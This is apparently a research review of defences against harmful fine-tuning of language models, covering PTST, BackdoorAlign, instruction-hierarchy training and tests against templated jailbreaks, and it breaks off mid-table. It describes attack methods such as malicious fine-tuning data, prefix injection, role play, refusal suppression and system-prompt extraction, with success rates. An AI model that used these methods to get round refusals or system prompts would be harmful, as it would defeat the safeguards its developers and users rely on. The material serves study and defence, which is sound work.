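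Lyu and colleagues chose the four categories, out of about ten, because fine-tuned models failed on them most often. A model's rate on DirectHarm4 therefore probably overstates how often it would answer harmful requests in general. But the requests use no jailbreak tricks, so a safe model should refuse nearly all of them.

### Reading the grid

The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 that Lyu and colleagues report for every pair of training and test templates. Each figure for a fine-tuned model is the average of three runs with different seeds. Pairs with the same template in training and testing are in bold.

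| Training template | Used with plain text | Used with Alpaca text | Used with minimal chat | Used with Alpaca chat | Used with safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.75 | 16.25 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain text | **40.08** | 29.50 | 7.83 | 9.42 | 0.42 |
| Alpaca text | 17.17 | **57.50** | 4.92 | 11.00 | 0.08 |
| Minimal chat | 34.08 | 33.50 | **11.00** | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca chat | 19.33 | 51.58 | 8.08 | **46.42** | 1.00 |
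| Safety chat | 29.50 | 63.00 | 6.83 | 18.92 | **18.08** |

The bold cells show the results of following the usual advice, and in each of them fine-tuning has made the model much less safe. The most surprising result is in the bottom right cell, where an owner who uses Meta's safety prompt in both phases gets an ASR of 18.08%, up from zero. An owner who uses minimal chat in both phases, with no safety prompt, gets 11.00%. Even training with the safety prompt and then dropping it gives a lower rate, 6.83%.

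If the owner leaves the safety prompt out of training but adds it when the model is used, the ASR is 1.08%, or about four of the 400 requests, with minimal chat as the training template. It is 1.00% or less with the other three training templates.

The low rates all come from adding the safety prompt at test time to a model fine-tuned without it. Using different templates for training and testing does not give this protection by itself. Training with safety chat and testing with Alpaca text produced the highest rate in the grid, 63.00%. A model trained in minimal chat answered nearly twice as many harmful requests in Alpaca chat (20.50%) as in its own template (11.00%).

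PTST lowers task accuracy somewhat. The model solved 33.51% of the GSM8K test problems with safety chat in both training and use, and 30.00% with minimal chat in training and safety chat in use. The original model solved 20.32% with minimal chat, and fine-tuning in that template raised this to 33.39%, so PTST kept about three quarters of the gain.

The choice of training template affects accuracy more than safety. After training in plain text, Alpaca text or Alpaca chat, the model solved only 22% to 24% of the problems with the safety prompt, little better than the original model in minimal chat. Minimal chat is therefore the most practical of the four training templates, even though its ASR under PTST is the highest by a very small margin. Outside PTST, some mismatches between training and test templates reduced accuracy below its level before fine-tuning. For example, a model trained in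 Alpaca text solved 6.06% of the problems in plain text, compared with 15.31% before fine-tuning.

### Other models and tasks

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and with two other training sets. OpenOrca contains general questions with worked reasoning from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and ChatDoctor contains conversations between patients and doctors. Every model in the table was tested with a safety prompt. The PTST models were trained with the minimal chat template. Each cell gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, with the task score in brackets.

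| Model and training data | Original model | Safety prompt in both phases | PTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.00 (6.52) | 18.08 (33.51) | 1.08 (30.00) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75 (69.45) | 27.00 (73.09) | 4.50 (72.40) |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50 (28.13) | 48.00 (51.86) | 19.00 (51.55) |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | 0.75 (20.05) | 21.50 (40.53) | 2.50 (46.84) |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05 (0.826) | 3.75 (0.846) | 1.50 (0.846) |

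The task score is accuracy on GSM8K for the first three rows and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, for OpenOrca. For ChatDoctor, it measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of real doctors, with 1 meaning identical. The GPT-3.5 and OpenOrca figures come from single training runs.

PTST was safer than the matched safety prompt in every row, with almost no loss of task accuracy except in the first row. But it did not always restore the original model's safety. Mistral still answered 19.00% of the harmful requests, about four times its original rate. Training Mistral in plain text gave a better result, with an ASR of 5.75% and an accuracy of 49.36%, so the best training template for one model may not be the best for another.

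Fine-tuning improved GPT-3.5 Turbo only slightly. Under the safety prompt, PTST raised its accuracy from 69.45% to 72.40% but also raised its ASR from 0.75% to 4.50%, so an owner might reasonably skip the fine-tuning. The low ASR was mostly due to the safety prompt itself, since the original model answered 27.25% of DirectHarm4 without one.

All of these are 2023 models. For more recent ones, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) offers some support for the second half of the rule. Combining a safety-oriented system prompt with a safety-oriented chat template increased refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, and no model refused any request in a harmless test set. But those models had not been fine-tuned by an owner, so the experiment does not test the mismatch.

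A simpler way to limit the damage would be to stop training sooner. Lyu and colleagues compared this with PTST by fine-tuning Llama 2 on GSM8K for six epochs and testing it at different points. With the same template in training and testing, the model was already less safe after one epoch, and its ASR generally rose with its accuracy. Under PTST the ASR stayed low throughout, so the model was safer at a given accuracy. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger maths dataset.

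PTST held up less well against optimised attacks. Lyu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, each with nonsense text that an algorithm had tuned to break Llama 2's refusals. The model trained on GSM8K with the minimal chat template answered 36.67% of them under that template and 15.00% under the safety prompt. The original model answered 4.00% and 2.00%, respectively.

### Swapping one safety prompt for another

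Lyu and colleagues tested whether an owner who has already trained with one safety prompt can restore safety by deploying a different one. They tried two further templates. Self-Reminder puts an instruction to be responsible before and after the user's request. In-context Defense puts a sample harmful request and its refusal before the real one. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

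| Training template | Used with safety chat | Used with Self-Reminder | Used with In-context Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal chat | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Safety chat | 18.08 | 6.92 | 1.58 |
| Self-Reminder | 10.08 | 21.50 | 3.08 |
| In-context Defense | 5.33 | 3.00 | 27.58 |

Testing with a different safety prompt from the one used in training is safer than testing with the same one, but never as safe as training without one. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety when they trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's prompt, then tested them with a shortened version of it or with the default prompt of another model family, MPT. Training a model to solve maths problems under one safety prompt evidently weakens the effect of others, at least similar ones. In-context Defense relies on examples and is the least similar of the three prompts, which may be why it was weakened the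 least.

The top row also contains a better result than the paper's main one. Training with minimal chat and testing with Self-Reminder gave an ASR of 0.17% and an accuracy of 31.26%, compared with 1.08% and 30.00% when testing with Meta's safety prompt.

### Harmful requests that look like maths problems

Owners can combine PTST with ordinary safety examples. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to the GSM8K training data. This cut the ASR on DirectHarm4 to 2.5% or less whenever the training and test templates matched, which leaves little for PTST to improve. But the safety examples resemble the requests in DirectHarm4, since both are mostly single-sentence requests for help with something harmful.

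A harder test is GSM-Danger, 100 requests that combine maths problems with harmful questions. In one of them, Billy works out how many beers to buy for a party, then wants to write a post urging his friends to hold a drunk-driving competition. The requests are much longer than the safety examples and resemble the training task. The table gives the percentage of them that Llama 2 answered.

| Training | Same template in use | Safety chat in use |
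|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, minimal chat | 4 | 0 |
| Minimal chat | 22 | 5 |
| Minimal chat and safety examples | 14 | 4 |
| Alpaca chat | 41 | 1 |
| Alpaca chat and safety examples | 13 | 1 |
| Safety chat | 38 | 38 |
| Safety chat and safety examples | 12 | 12 |

Safety examples helped when the owner used the same template in both phases, but at least 12% of the requests still got through with each of the three templates. PTST without safety examples let through 1% or 5%, and adding the examples changed almost nothing. The main weakness of safety examples is that they depend on guessing what attackers will ask, and the comparison suggests that the benefit of PTST does not.

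The test is narrow, though. All 100 requests are for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour, such as drunk driving or drug use. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference between 4% and 5% is one request.

### Does compliance attach to the training template?

Lyu and colleagues tentatively suggest on the poster for their paper that fine-tuning on a task may "overload" the model's behaviour under the training template, so that it tries to do the task whatever the request and no longer refuses. They describe what happens when the owner switches templates as a kind of compositional generalisation, in which the model keeps its skill at the task but also takes account of the safety instructions in the new template. They admit in the paper that their understanding "remains quite limited", and on the poster they ask readers for a simple theory.

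The paper's grid allows a rough check of whether compliance is tied to the training template. If it is, the least safe model under each test template should be the one trained with that template. This is true for four of the five test templates. The exception is Alpaca text, where training in safety chat did more damage (63.00%) than training in Alpaca text (57.50%). The safety-chat model never saw the Alpaca wording during fine-tuning, so it could not have learned to comply in response to it.

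Before any fine-tuning, the original model refused least reliably in the Alpaca text template, where it answered 16.25% of the requests. Fine-tuning in any of the five templates raised that to at least 29.50%. Refusals were weak in both text templates from the start, and both did badly whichever template was used for training. The result therefore seems to depend on whether fine-tuning used the test template and how firmly the model refused in that template before. The safety prompt does well on both counts, because it is kept out of training and the original model answered none of the requests with it in place.

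The explanation also fits the failure with a second safety prompt, if compliance can spread from one template to similar ones. But that assumption makes the explanation harder to disprove, because nobody has a measure of how similar two templates must be for compliance to spread.

### Why refusals depend on template tokens

Later work helps explain why a model might refuse in one template and answer in another. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which shares some authors with the PTST paper, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If the opening words largely settle whether the model refuses, then refusal depends on the model's state just before it starts to write, when it has just processed the end of the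 prompt template.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, examined the internals of six small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They focused on the template tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. Tokens before the request cannot carry information about it, because these models process text from left to right.

They first measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. With harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request towards the template tokens after it. In one part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, it shifted from the word "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

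Attention does not prove that the model uses this information, so they also ran a harmful request through the model while replacing some of its internal values with those from a harmless request of the same length. Replacing values at the template tokens, in only a few attention heads, pushed the model strongly towards complying. In most of the models, replacing values at the request itself had much less effect. When they kept replacing the template values while the model wrote its answer, it complied with harmful requests about as often as, or more often than, under established jailbreak attacks, even though the wording of the request had not changed.

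In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal state at the last token of the user's request mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, while its state at the last token of the whole prompt mainly encodes whether the model will refuse. They began this work after noticing that refusals dropped significantly when they removed the template tokens after the request.

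Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They report that the models complied, but that the internal signal of harmfulness changed very little. This fits the idea that refusals can survive under another template. If a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful and has only lost the link between that representation and refusing, a template not used in fine-tuning might restore the link. This connection is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues did not test PTST.

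Experiments that remove template tokens can exaggerate the tokens' importance. *ASCII Attack* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, with and without its chat template. Without the template, the output was often nonsense. It contained no refusal phrases, so a keyword test counted it as compliance and gave a template effect of 52.5 points, three to six times as large as the effects that judges of harmful content found. The template can also affect different models in opposite directions. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the official chat template made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harder to jailbreak but made Qwen3-4B easier.

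This research explains fairly well the gap between chat and text templates in the PTST grid. The text templates lack the closing instruction marker, and the original Llama 2 was several times more likely to answer harmful requests without that marker. The research explains the safety prompt's effect less directly, because minimal chat and safety chat have the same marker after the request and differ only in what comes before it. A safety prompt could still influence what the model computes at the marker, since computation at a token can depend on earlier tokens, but Leong and colleagues analysed only the part of the template after the request.

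### A 2026 test with the chat template itself

The most direct recent test uses no safety prompts and varies only the chat template. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a dataset and from the word probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained three students from 2024, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on the harmless Dolly instructions. Some runs used the model's chat template, and others used the same text without any of the special markers.

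The table shows the percentage of requests that the students answered on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests.

| Student and training format | Used with chat template | Used without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 26.72 | 35.15 |
| Distilled with chat template | 30.86 | 54.39 |
| Distilled without it | 27.36 | 50.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 16.04 | 19.92 |
| Distilled with chat template | 51.36 | 71.51 |
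| Distilled without it | 19.18 | 40.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 36.29 | 44.92 |
| Distilled with chat template | 40.99 | 54.09 |
| Distilled without it | 34.93 | 57.65 |

The results for students trained without the chat template fit Lyu and colleagues' explanation. Their compliance rose by 13 to 21 points in the format they were trained in, but stayed within about 3 points of the original model's in the chat template. The results for students trained with the chat template do not fit, because their refusals weakened in the chat template and even more without it, although they had never trained without it.

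Using different templates for fine-tuning and testing therefore seems to protect refusals in only one direction. Refusals survived when the test template was the one in which the original model refused best and that template had not been used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the chat template and testing with raw text gave no protection. The PTST grid shows the same asymmetry, with a safety prompt in place of the chat template.

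Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. Budathoki and colleagues estimated each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, with the chat template in place. After distillation without the template, this direction had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original model's, where 1 means identical. After distillation with the template, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75.

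Some of the other results are less clear-cut. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the Llama student trained without the chat template still rose from 12.18% to 29.81% when tested with it. For the Llama and Gemma students, most of the damage also disappeared when the student used the chat template in training but the teacher did not. That is hard to explain if compliance is simply tied to the template used to train the student.

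The safer students also learned less. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.35 to 30.18 when it was trained with the chat template, but only to 23.63 without it. The safer students may have kept their refusals because training changed them less. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the Llama student distilled without the template scored lower on the task, yet higher on HarmBench, than one given ordinary fine-tuning with it. That comparison is weak because the two models differ in training method as well as format. The right-hand column of the table is stronger evidence against the explanation. It shows that the safer students became much more compliant when tested without the template, so training did change them considerably, but on SORRY-Bench most of that change did not carry over to the chat template.

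Mixing the two formats was a poor compromise. When half of the training examples used the chat template, Gemma got nearly all of the task improvement (29.60) but also about two thirds of the damage, with a SORRY-Bench rate of 38.94%. An owner who wants the protection probably has to keep the deployment template out of training entirely. A safety prompt is easy to leave out. PTST with minimal chat also lost much less accuracy than distillation without the chat template.

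Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the templates earlier, during safety training, so that refusals hold up when the format changes. Some recent methods try to make refusals less dependent on particular tokens. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that its internal signals for harmfulness and refusal stay linked throughout the prompt and the answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), for models that reason before they answer, collects refusals that hold under three forms of the template and uses them to find the input tokens that most influence refusal. Leong and colleagues tried a fix that needs no retraining. They monitored the model for signs of harmful content as it wrote and strengthened its internal signal of harm whenever they found any. This lowered the success rate of one automated jailbreak method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 56.6% to 16.2%.

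## Keeping the system prompt separate from user text

BackdoorAlign and PTST both put text in the system prompt and assume that users cannot undo its effect. BackdoorAlign's secret string contains no instruction, so it only has to be present for the model to react to it. With PTST, the model also has to follow the safety prompt's instructions when a user asks for the opposite.

### Role markers in a single sequence

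Chat software gives each piece of text a role, such as system, user or assistant. Special tokens called role markers show where each role's text begins and ends. In the format for Llama 3, a 2024 family of open models from Meta, one marker opens the whole conversation. Two more enclose the word "system", the system prompt follows, and another marker ends the turn. The user's message has the same form, with "user" in place of "system". The sequence ends with the label for the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

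The model receives the system prompt and user text as a single sequence of tokens and processes them all with the same weights. The markers that separate them are also tokens, and nothing in the usual design forces the model to obey the text that follows a marker. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compare this to a computer that runs every instruction with the operating system's full privileges. Enforced levels of access solved that problem for computers, but whether a language model gives the system prompt priority depends only on its training.

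Some formats do not mark the boundary between the system prompt and user text. The template for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has no system role and joins the system prompt to the user's message (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *How Language Models Choose Sides*).

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an explicit ranking of instructions by source, which they called the instruction hierarchy. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, then text from tools such as web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't continue without following it. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

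The training data cover both cases. To create examples of instructions that fit together, the researchers have a model write a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. They then place the parts at different levels of the ranking. The target answer is the one the model would give if the whole request were in the system message.

When instructions conflict, the model is usually trained to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For example, a system message might forbid legal advice while a user message, written by another model, tries to get some. Tasks such as summarising need stricter treatment, because any instruction in the user's text is just part of the text to summarise. For these tasks, the researchers generated answers with an extra system message that said so, discarded those that followed the instruction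 in the user's text, and trained the model on the rest without the extra message.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with hierarchy examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. The examples improved resistance to system-prompt extraction by 63%, but also made the model refuse more harmless messages that looked like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, with no special training, was much less effective.

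Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The ranking may not explain this gain. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, where the ranking gives the model no reason to ignore them.

### How well models hold the ranking

Early tests by outside researchers were discouraging. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and a Claude model, pairs of conflicting instructions. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The models followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time, but when the two conflicted, they followed the system prompt only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time.

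Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Gemma 4 31B 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored 71.1% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The improvement over Geng and colleagues' results is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the tests differ. On a shared set of direct requests to break a rule, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance with it from 78.3% to 93.2%.

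A model can also follow an instruction for reasons unrelated to the instruction's role. To check for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared each conflict between the system prompt and the user's message with a version in which both instructions were in the user's message. They tested eight open models, which followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts. Moving an instruction into the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, but made Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 29 points less likely to. When the user's message used jailbreak-style wording, the two Llama models in the test almost never followed the system prompt.

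These results seem to weaken the case for PTST, since much of the evidence for it comes from a small Llama model. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only instructions about things like format, vocabulary and style, where the model has no strong reason to favour the developer's instructions. Safety training has already taught the model the refusals that a safety prompt requires, so that prompt should be easier for the model to follow. This advantage shrinks if fine-tuning has weakened the refusals.

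OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on safety prompts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, while a second model searched for messages that would make it break them. A short program checked each answer. Across 16 tests, the model's average success at keeping to the instruction ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers then put a safety policy in the system prompt and tested the model on difficult safety conversations. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful, even though its hierarchy training had included no such conversations. It became slightly worse at general chat.

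### Roles or shortcuts

A model can pass such tests without distinguishing the system prompt from user text. Most training and test sets put every hostile instruction in the user's message, so a model that has learned to reject instructions for their hostile wording will score as well as one that has learned to reject them because they come from the user.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind BackdoorAlign, distinguished between the two explanations. They wrote system prompts with a rule about when to refuse, then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rule, either in the user's message or in the system prompt itself. A model that recognises roles should refuse less often when the sentence is in the system prompt, because the developer has lifted the rule.

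| Model | Refusals, sentence in user message | Refusals, sentence in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on hierarchy data | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to roles. It refused almost every time, wherever the sentence came from. This does not show that OpenAI's models have the same fault, because the test set was small and the hierarchy data followed Wallace and colleagues' method but were not OpenAI's own.

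The group then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat everything in the user's message as data. The training set had about 2,300 harmless examples, so the model had no attacks to memorise. Its resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90%, but it was partly using the type of task to decide which text to follow. When the researchers swapped the system and user texts, the answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this but exposed a second shortcut, which was to give special weight to whatever came first. Putting a few general sentences before the main instruction cut the model's success on one test from 100% to below 50%. Blank filler had a similar effect, and so did changing the position numbers that mark each token's place.

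Position may matter for BackdoorAlign, which puts 150 random tokens ahead of the developer's system prompt. In a model with this shortcut, the secret string would take the favoured position at the start, and the developer's instructions might lose some of their authority over the user's. Wang and colleagues measured general ability with the string in place, but their benchmarks contain no conflicts between developer and user instructions, so they would not have detected this side effect.

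Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, similarly found that larger models' internal signals for who wrote a passage depend more on its style than on its role markers. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links supervised training against prompt attacks to shortcuts that cause false refusals and worse performance on harmless inputs.

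One response is to make roles easier for the model to tell apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message. With the original training data, this raised resistance to one type of extraction attack from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma 2. *ASIDE* (2025) separates instructions from data in the model's architecture, which also made its models more robust to injected instructions. Both approaches change how the model processes its input, so a customer who can only upload training examples could not add them.

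### Does fine-tuning weaken the ranking?

The evidence for models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks is indirect. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. Their scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require written answers, but changed by at most three points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lower case, one model wrote a single sentence and used capitals. If fine-tuning can make a model neglect a simple instruction that nothing contradicts, it could plausibly make the model neglect a safety prompt too.

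In the PTST results, by contrast, Llama 2 still responded to the system prompt after fine-tuning on maths problems. Adding a safety prompt prevented most of its harmful answers on DirectHarm4. However, the requests in that test ask for something harmful without telling the model to disregard its instructions. A proper test would measure how often a model follows the system prompt when user text openly conflicts with it, before and after fine-tuning on a harmless task. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

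### Who writes the system prompt

The company that runs a chat product writes the system prompt, and the public can only type messages. Lyu and colleagues assume this situation, in which the owner enforces the test template. The company can keep a safety prompt or a secret string in front of every conversation. A user who wants to get past the safety prompt has to get the model to ignore it, so the ranking matters here.

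With a developer interface, the provider runs the model, a developer builds an application on it and the public uses the application. Wallace and colleagues described the system message as text from the application's developer. OpenAI has since added a separate developer message, which ranks between the system message and the user's, so the provider can keep the top level for itself.

BackdoorAlign fits this arrangement well because the provider can put the secret string in front of whatever system prompt the customer writes. The examples shown in Wang and colleagues' paper use the same customer prompt in training and in use, but a real customer could change it at any time.

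PTST fits less well here because the customer owns the model and decides whether to include a safety prompt, and only an honest customer will include one. A provider could place its own safety prompt above the customer's text, but the model would then have to follow the provider over the customer when they conflict. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Mini did this in 86% of conflicts. The extra training didn't change that rate, though it raised the model's success in conflicts between system and user messages from 84% to 95%.

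Whoever runs a model with downloadable weights writes the entire sequence, including the role markers, and can leave out the safety prompt or the secret string. A model that relied on PTST would then lose its protection, and would refuse even less reliably if the person also dropped the chat markers. The protection depends on who runs the model, not on whether its weights are public. A company that downloads Llama 2, fine-tunes it and offers it through its own website has the same control as any other operator of a chat product.

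### Leaks, and what they give away

System prompts are hard to keep secret. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that extracting them was straightforward, even when the prompt told the model not to repeat it. Current models resist better, but unevenly. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, the 32 configurations followed rules against disclosing information 82.0% of the time on average. Among the 12 configurations in the paper's main tables, the rate ranged from 56.0% for Qwen 3 235B to 99.3% for Gemma 4 31B.

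Even a high rate of resisting attacks may not be enough, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini on tasks that included guarding passwords and hiding the system prompt. After extra training, 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers made about 52 attempts per task and broke 11.7% of the tasks. A second model that checked the answers lowered this to 7.1%. A provider should probably plan for a secret prompt to leak.

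A leak does limited damage, because a user of a hosted model who learns the secret string still can't stop the provider from adding it to the next request. The string mainly helps someone who can still influence training. Users can query the finished model only after its training run has ended, so a leak through the model's answers comes too late to affect that run. The leak becomes dangerous if the provider reuses the string for another customer or for a second round of training on the same model.

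Keeping the string secret doesn't stop someone who has the model's weights, because they can leave it out without knowing what it is. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model lost much of its protection without the string, but not all of it.

PTST does not depend on secrecy. Lyu and colleagues used a safety prompt that Meta had already published. Wallace and colleagues point out that knowing the wording of a system prompt can help an attacker plan other attacks, so there is still some reason not to publicise it. The greater risk for PTST is that the model follows the user despite the safety prompt. This can't happen to BackdoorAlign in quite the same way, because its trigger is a string of random tokens and contains no instruction for a user to override. A user might still find wording that weakens the model's response to the trigger.

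## The 2025 test with unseen prompt templates

Most of the harmful requests in the two 2024 papers are worded plainly. An attacker can also wrap a request in extra text, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) tested BackdoorAlign, PTST and several other defences against requests wrapped in this way. On Llama 2, BackdoorAlign and PTST let through between 42% and 79% of them.

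### How the test works

The test assumes a commercial fine-tuning service with a malicious customer. It has three stages:

1. The provider gives the model safety training on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. All the harmful requests are in direct form, with no extra text around them.
2. The customer uploads 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Of these, 900 teach a harmless task and 100 pair harmful requests with compliant answers. The customer wraps all 100 harmful requests in the same template.
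3. The customer sends the fine-tuned model new harmful requests in that template.

The harmless task is judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), sorting news stories by topic (AGNews) or solving maths problems (GSM8K). The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of answers that a moderation classifier labels as harmful.

Jiang and Pan compared direct requests with three templates:

- Prefix injection makes the answer begin with words of agreement.
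- Role play asks for an answer from an invented character who has no restrictions.
- Refusal suppression sets writing rules that forbid apologies, warnings and the usual vocabulary of refusals.

An "unseen" template is one that was not used in safety training. The attacker does use it in fine-tuning, training the model for 20 epochs on 100 examples that all pair the template with a compliant answer. This makes the test harder to pass than one with a new jailbreak. It measures whether refusals trained on direct requests carry over to the template despite this fine-tuning.

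The attacker writes these templates, whereas the owner chose all the templates in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The extra text usually goes into the user's message, so the provider can still put a secret string or a safety prompt before it.

### Results on Llama 2

The most detailed results are for Llama-2-7B, the 2023 base model without Meta's chat and safety training. Jiang and Pan did the safety training themselves. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, averaged over the three tasks.

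| Defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 78.8 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Plain safety training | 38.8 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| BackdoorAlign | 36.2 | 79.0 | 48.8 | 60.9 |
| PTST | 27.8 | 78.4 | 42.2 | 55.4 |

Under prefix injection, neither defence improved on plain safety training, and all three rates were within four points of the rate for the model with no safety training. Under role play, BackdoorAlign helped by 10 points and PTST by 17. Under refusal suppression, PTST helped by about five points and BackdoorAlign did not help. Task accuracy stayed within about two points of that of plain safety training throughout.

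Jiang and Pan ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Under refusal suppression, PTST let through 27.8% of requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K but 70.8% after SST2.

Prefix injection probably works so well on this model because the template puts words of agreement at the start of the answer, so the model only has to continue. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Once the answer has begun with agreement, there may be little left to make the model refuse. A customer can do this only if the service lets them write the start of the model's answer. With the chat models described below, the template only asks the model to begin with agreement.

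Defences that don't use the system prompt had the same weakness. Of these, *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did best on direct requests. During safety training, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model according to how much that step would help it learn harmful answers. It let through 3.5% of direct requests, but 63.6% under prefix injection, 50.1% under role play and 54.5% under refusal suppression. In Jiang and Pan's experiment, all the harmful data available for the simulation was in direct form, which may be why the protection did not carry over to the other templates.

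### Two newer small models

Jiang and Pan repeated the test on two chat models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The developers had already given these models safety training, and Jiang and Pan added their own. The developers may have used similar templates, so "unseen" refers only to the added training. The table again gives the average ASR over three tasks.

| Model and defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
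|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, plain safety training | 19.5 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, BackdoorAlign | 11.7 | 59.7 | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, PTST | 18.8 | 64.1 | 22.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.2, plain safety training | 33.7 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2, BackdoorAlign | 43.7 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2, PTST | 31.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 64.8 |

On Qwen, under prefix injection, BackdoorAlign did 17 points worse than plain safety training and PTST did 22 points worse. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because both defences were worse on each of the three tasks. In a further test that used high-school chemistry questions as the harmless task, PTST was again 22 points worse (66.0% against 44.0%), but BackdoorAlign was only about four points worse.

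Jiang and Pan don't explain this result. Booster and the other defences that act during safety training also did worse than plain safety training here, so the explanation may be that plain safety training did unusually well. But PTST clearly helped on Qwen under refusal suppression, lowering the ASR by almost 13 points.

On Llama 3.2, BackdoorAlign did worse than plain safety training under every template, with a 10-point gap on direct requests. PTST was within three points of plain safety training throughout. BackdoorAlign also lowered task accuracy on Qwen by five or six points, a larger drop than Wang and colleagues found in their tests.

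### Longer fine-tuning and harmless data

Jiang and Pan fine-tuned Qwen on AGNews for 50 and 100 epochs, up from 20, to see whether the defences wear off. The table gives the ASR under prefix injection.

| Defence | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 41.4 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
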